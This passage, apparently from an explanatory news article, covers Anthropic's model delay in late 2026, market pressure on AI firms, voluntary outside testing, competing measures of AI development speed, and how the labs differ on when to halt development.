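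The quarrel made the companies sound further apart than they were. Five days later, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman published an essay asking for AI development that preserves "humanity's control over its own future".

### The pull of the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the company announced that its next model would be late, so it did not have to sell them while publicly explaining the delay. Demand for the shares was strong even though investors were becoming less enthusiastic about AI. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

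Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall on 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Such worries could slow the whole industry by making it harder to raise money for new chips. They could also push individual companies to hurry, to show investors that their spending was paying off. Anthropic felt this pressure less than it might have because of its founders' votes and large cash reserves. OpenAI had no traded shares yet but expected to list in 2027, and a poor market would make strong sales more important to it.

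Despite all this, Anthropic postponed a model and some products. Losing customers to a competitor during the delay would better test its independence from shareholders.

### What to measure and when to stop

By December, the companies were closer to agreement on outside testing than on any other issue. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both now let outsiders look for misbehaviour that their own tests might miss. Amodei wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. In his November essay, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a way to govern the overall pace of frontier AI development. He would let states impose stricter rules in most areas.

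The companies had no common measure of speed. METR used Anthropic's index, Google DeepMind has its own internal index, and OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's release. But it is hard to use one company's index to check whether another is keeping to an agreed pace, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. Under the first estimate, but not the second, Anthropic would have broken a treaty that limited the growth rate to 1.5.

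The companies differ more about when anyone should stop. Amodei thinks that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His speed limit would control how quickly models help produce better ones, but it would not cap their ability. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, together with shared safety standards for stronger models. Taken literally, such a limit would require a company to stop when a model reached it. But they want the limits to evolve, so the company could continue if whoever set them agreed to raise them.

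In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to delay its next model further. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company will do so if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will make that judgement itself, while its competitors continue to train their own models.
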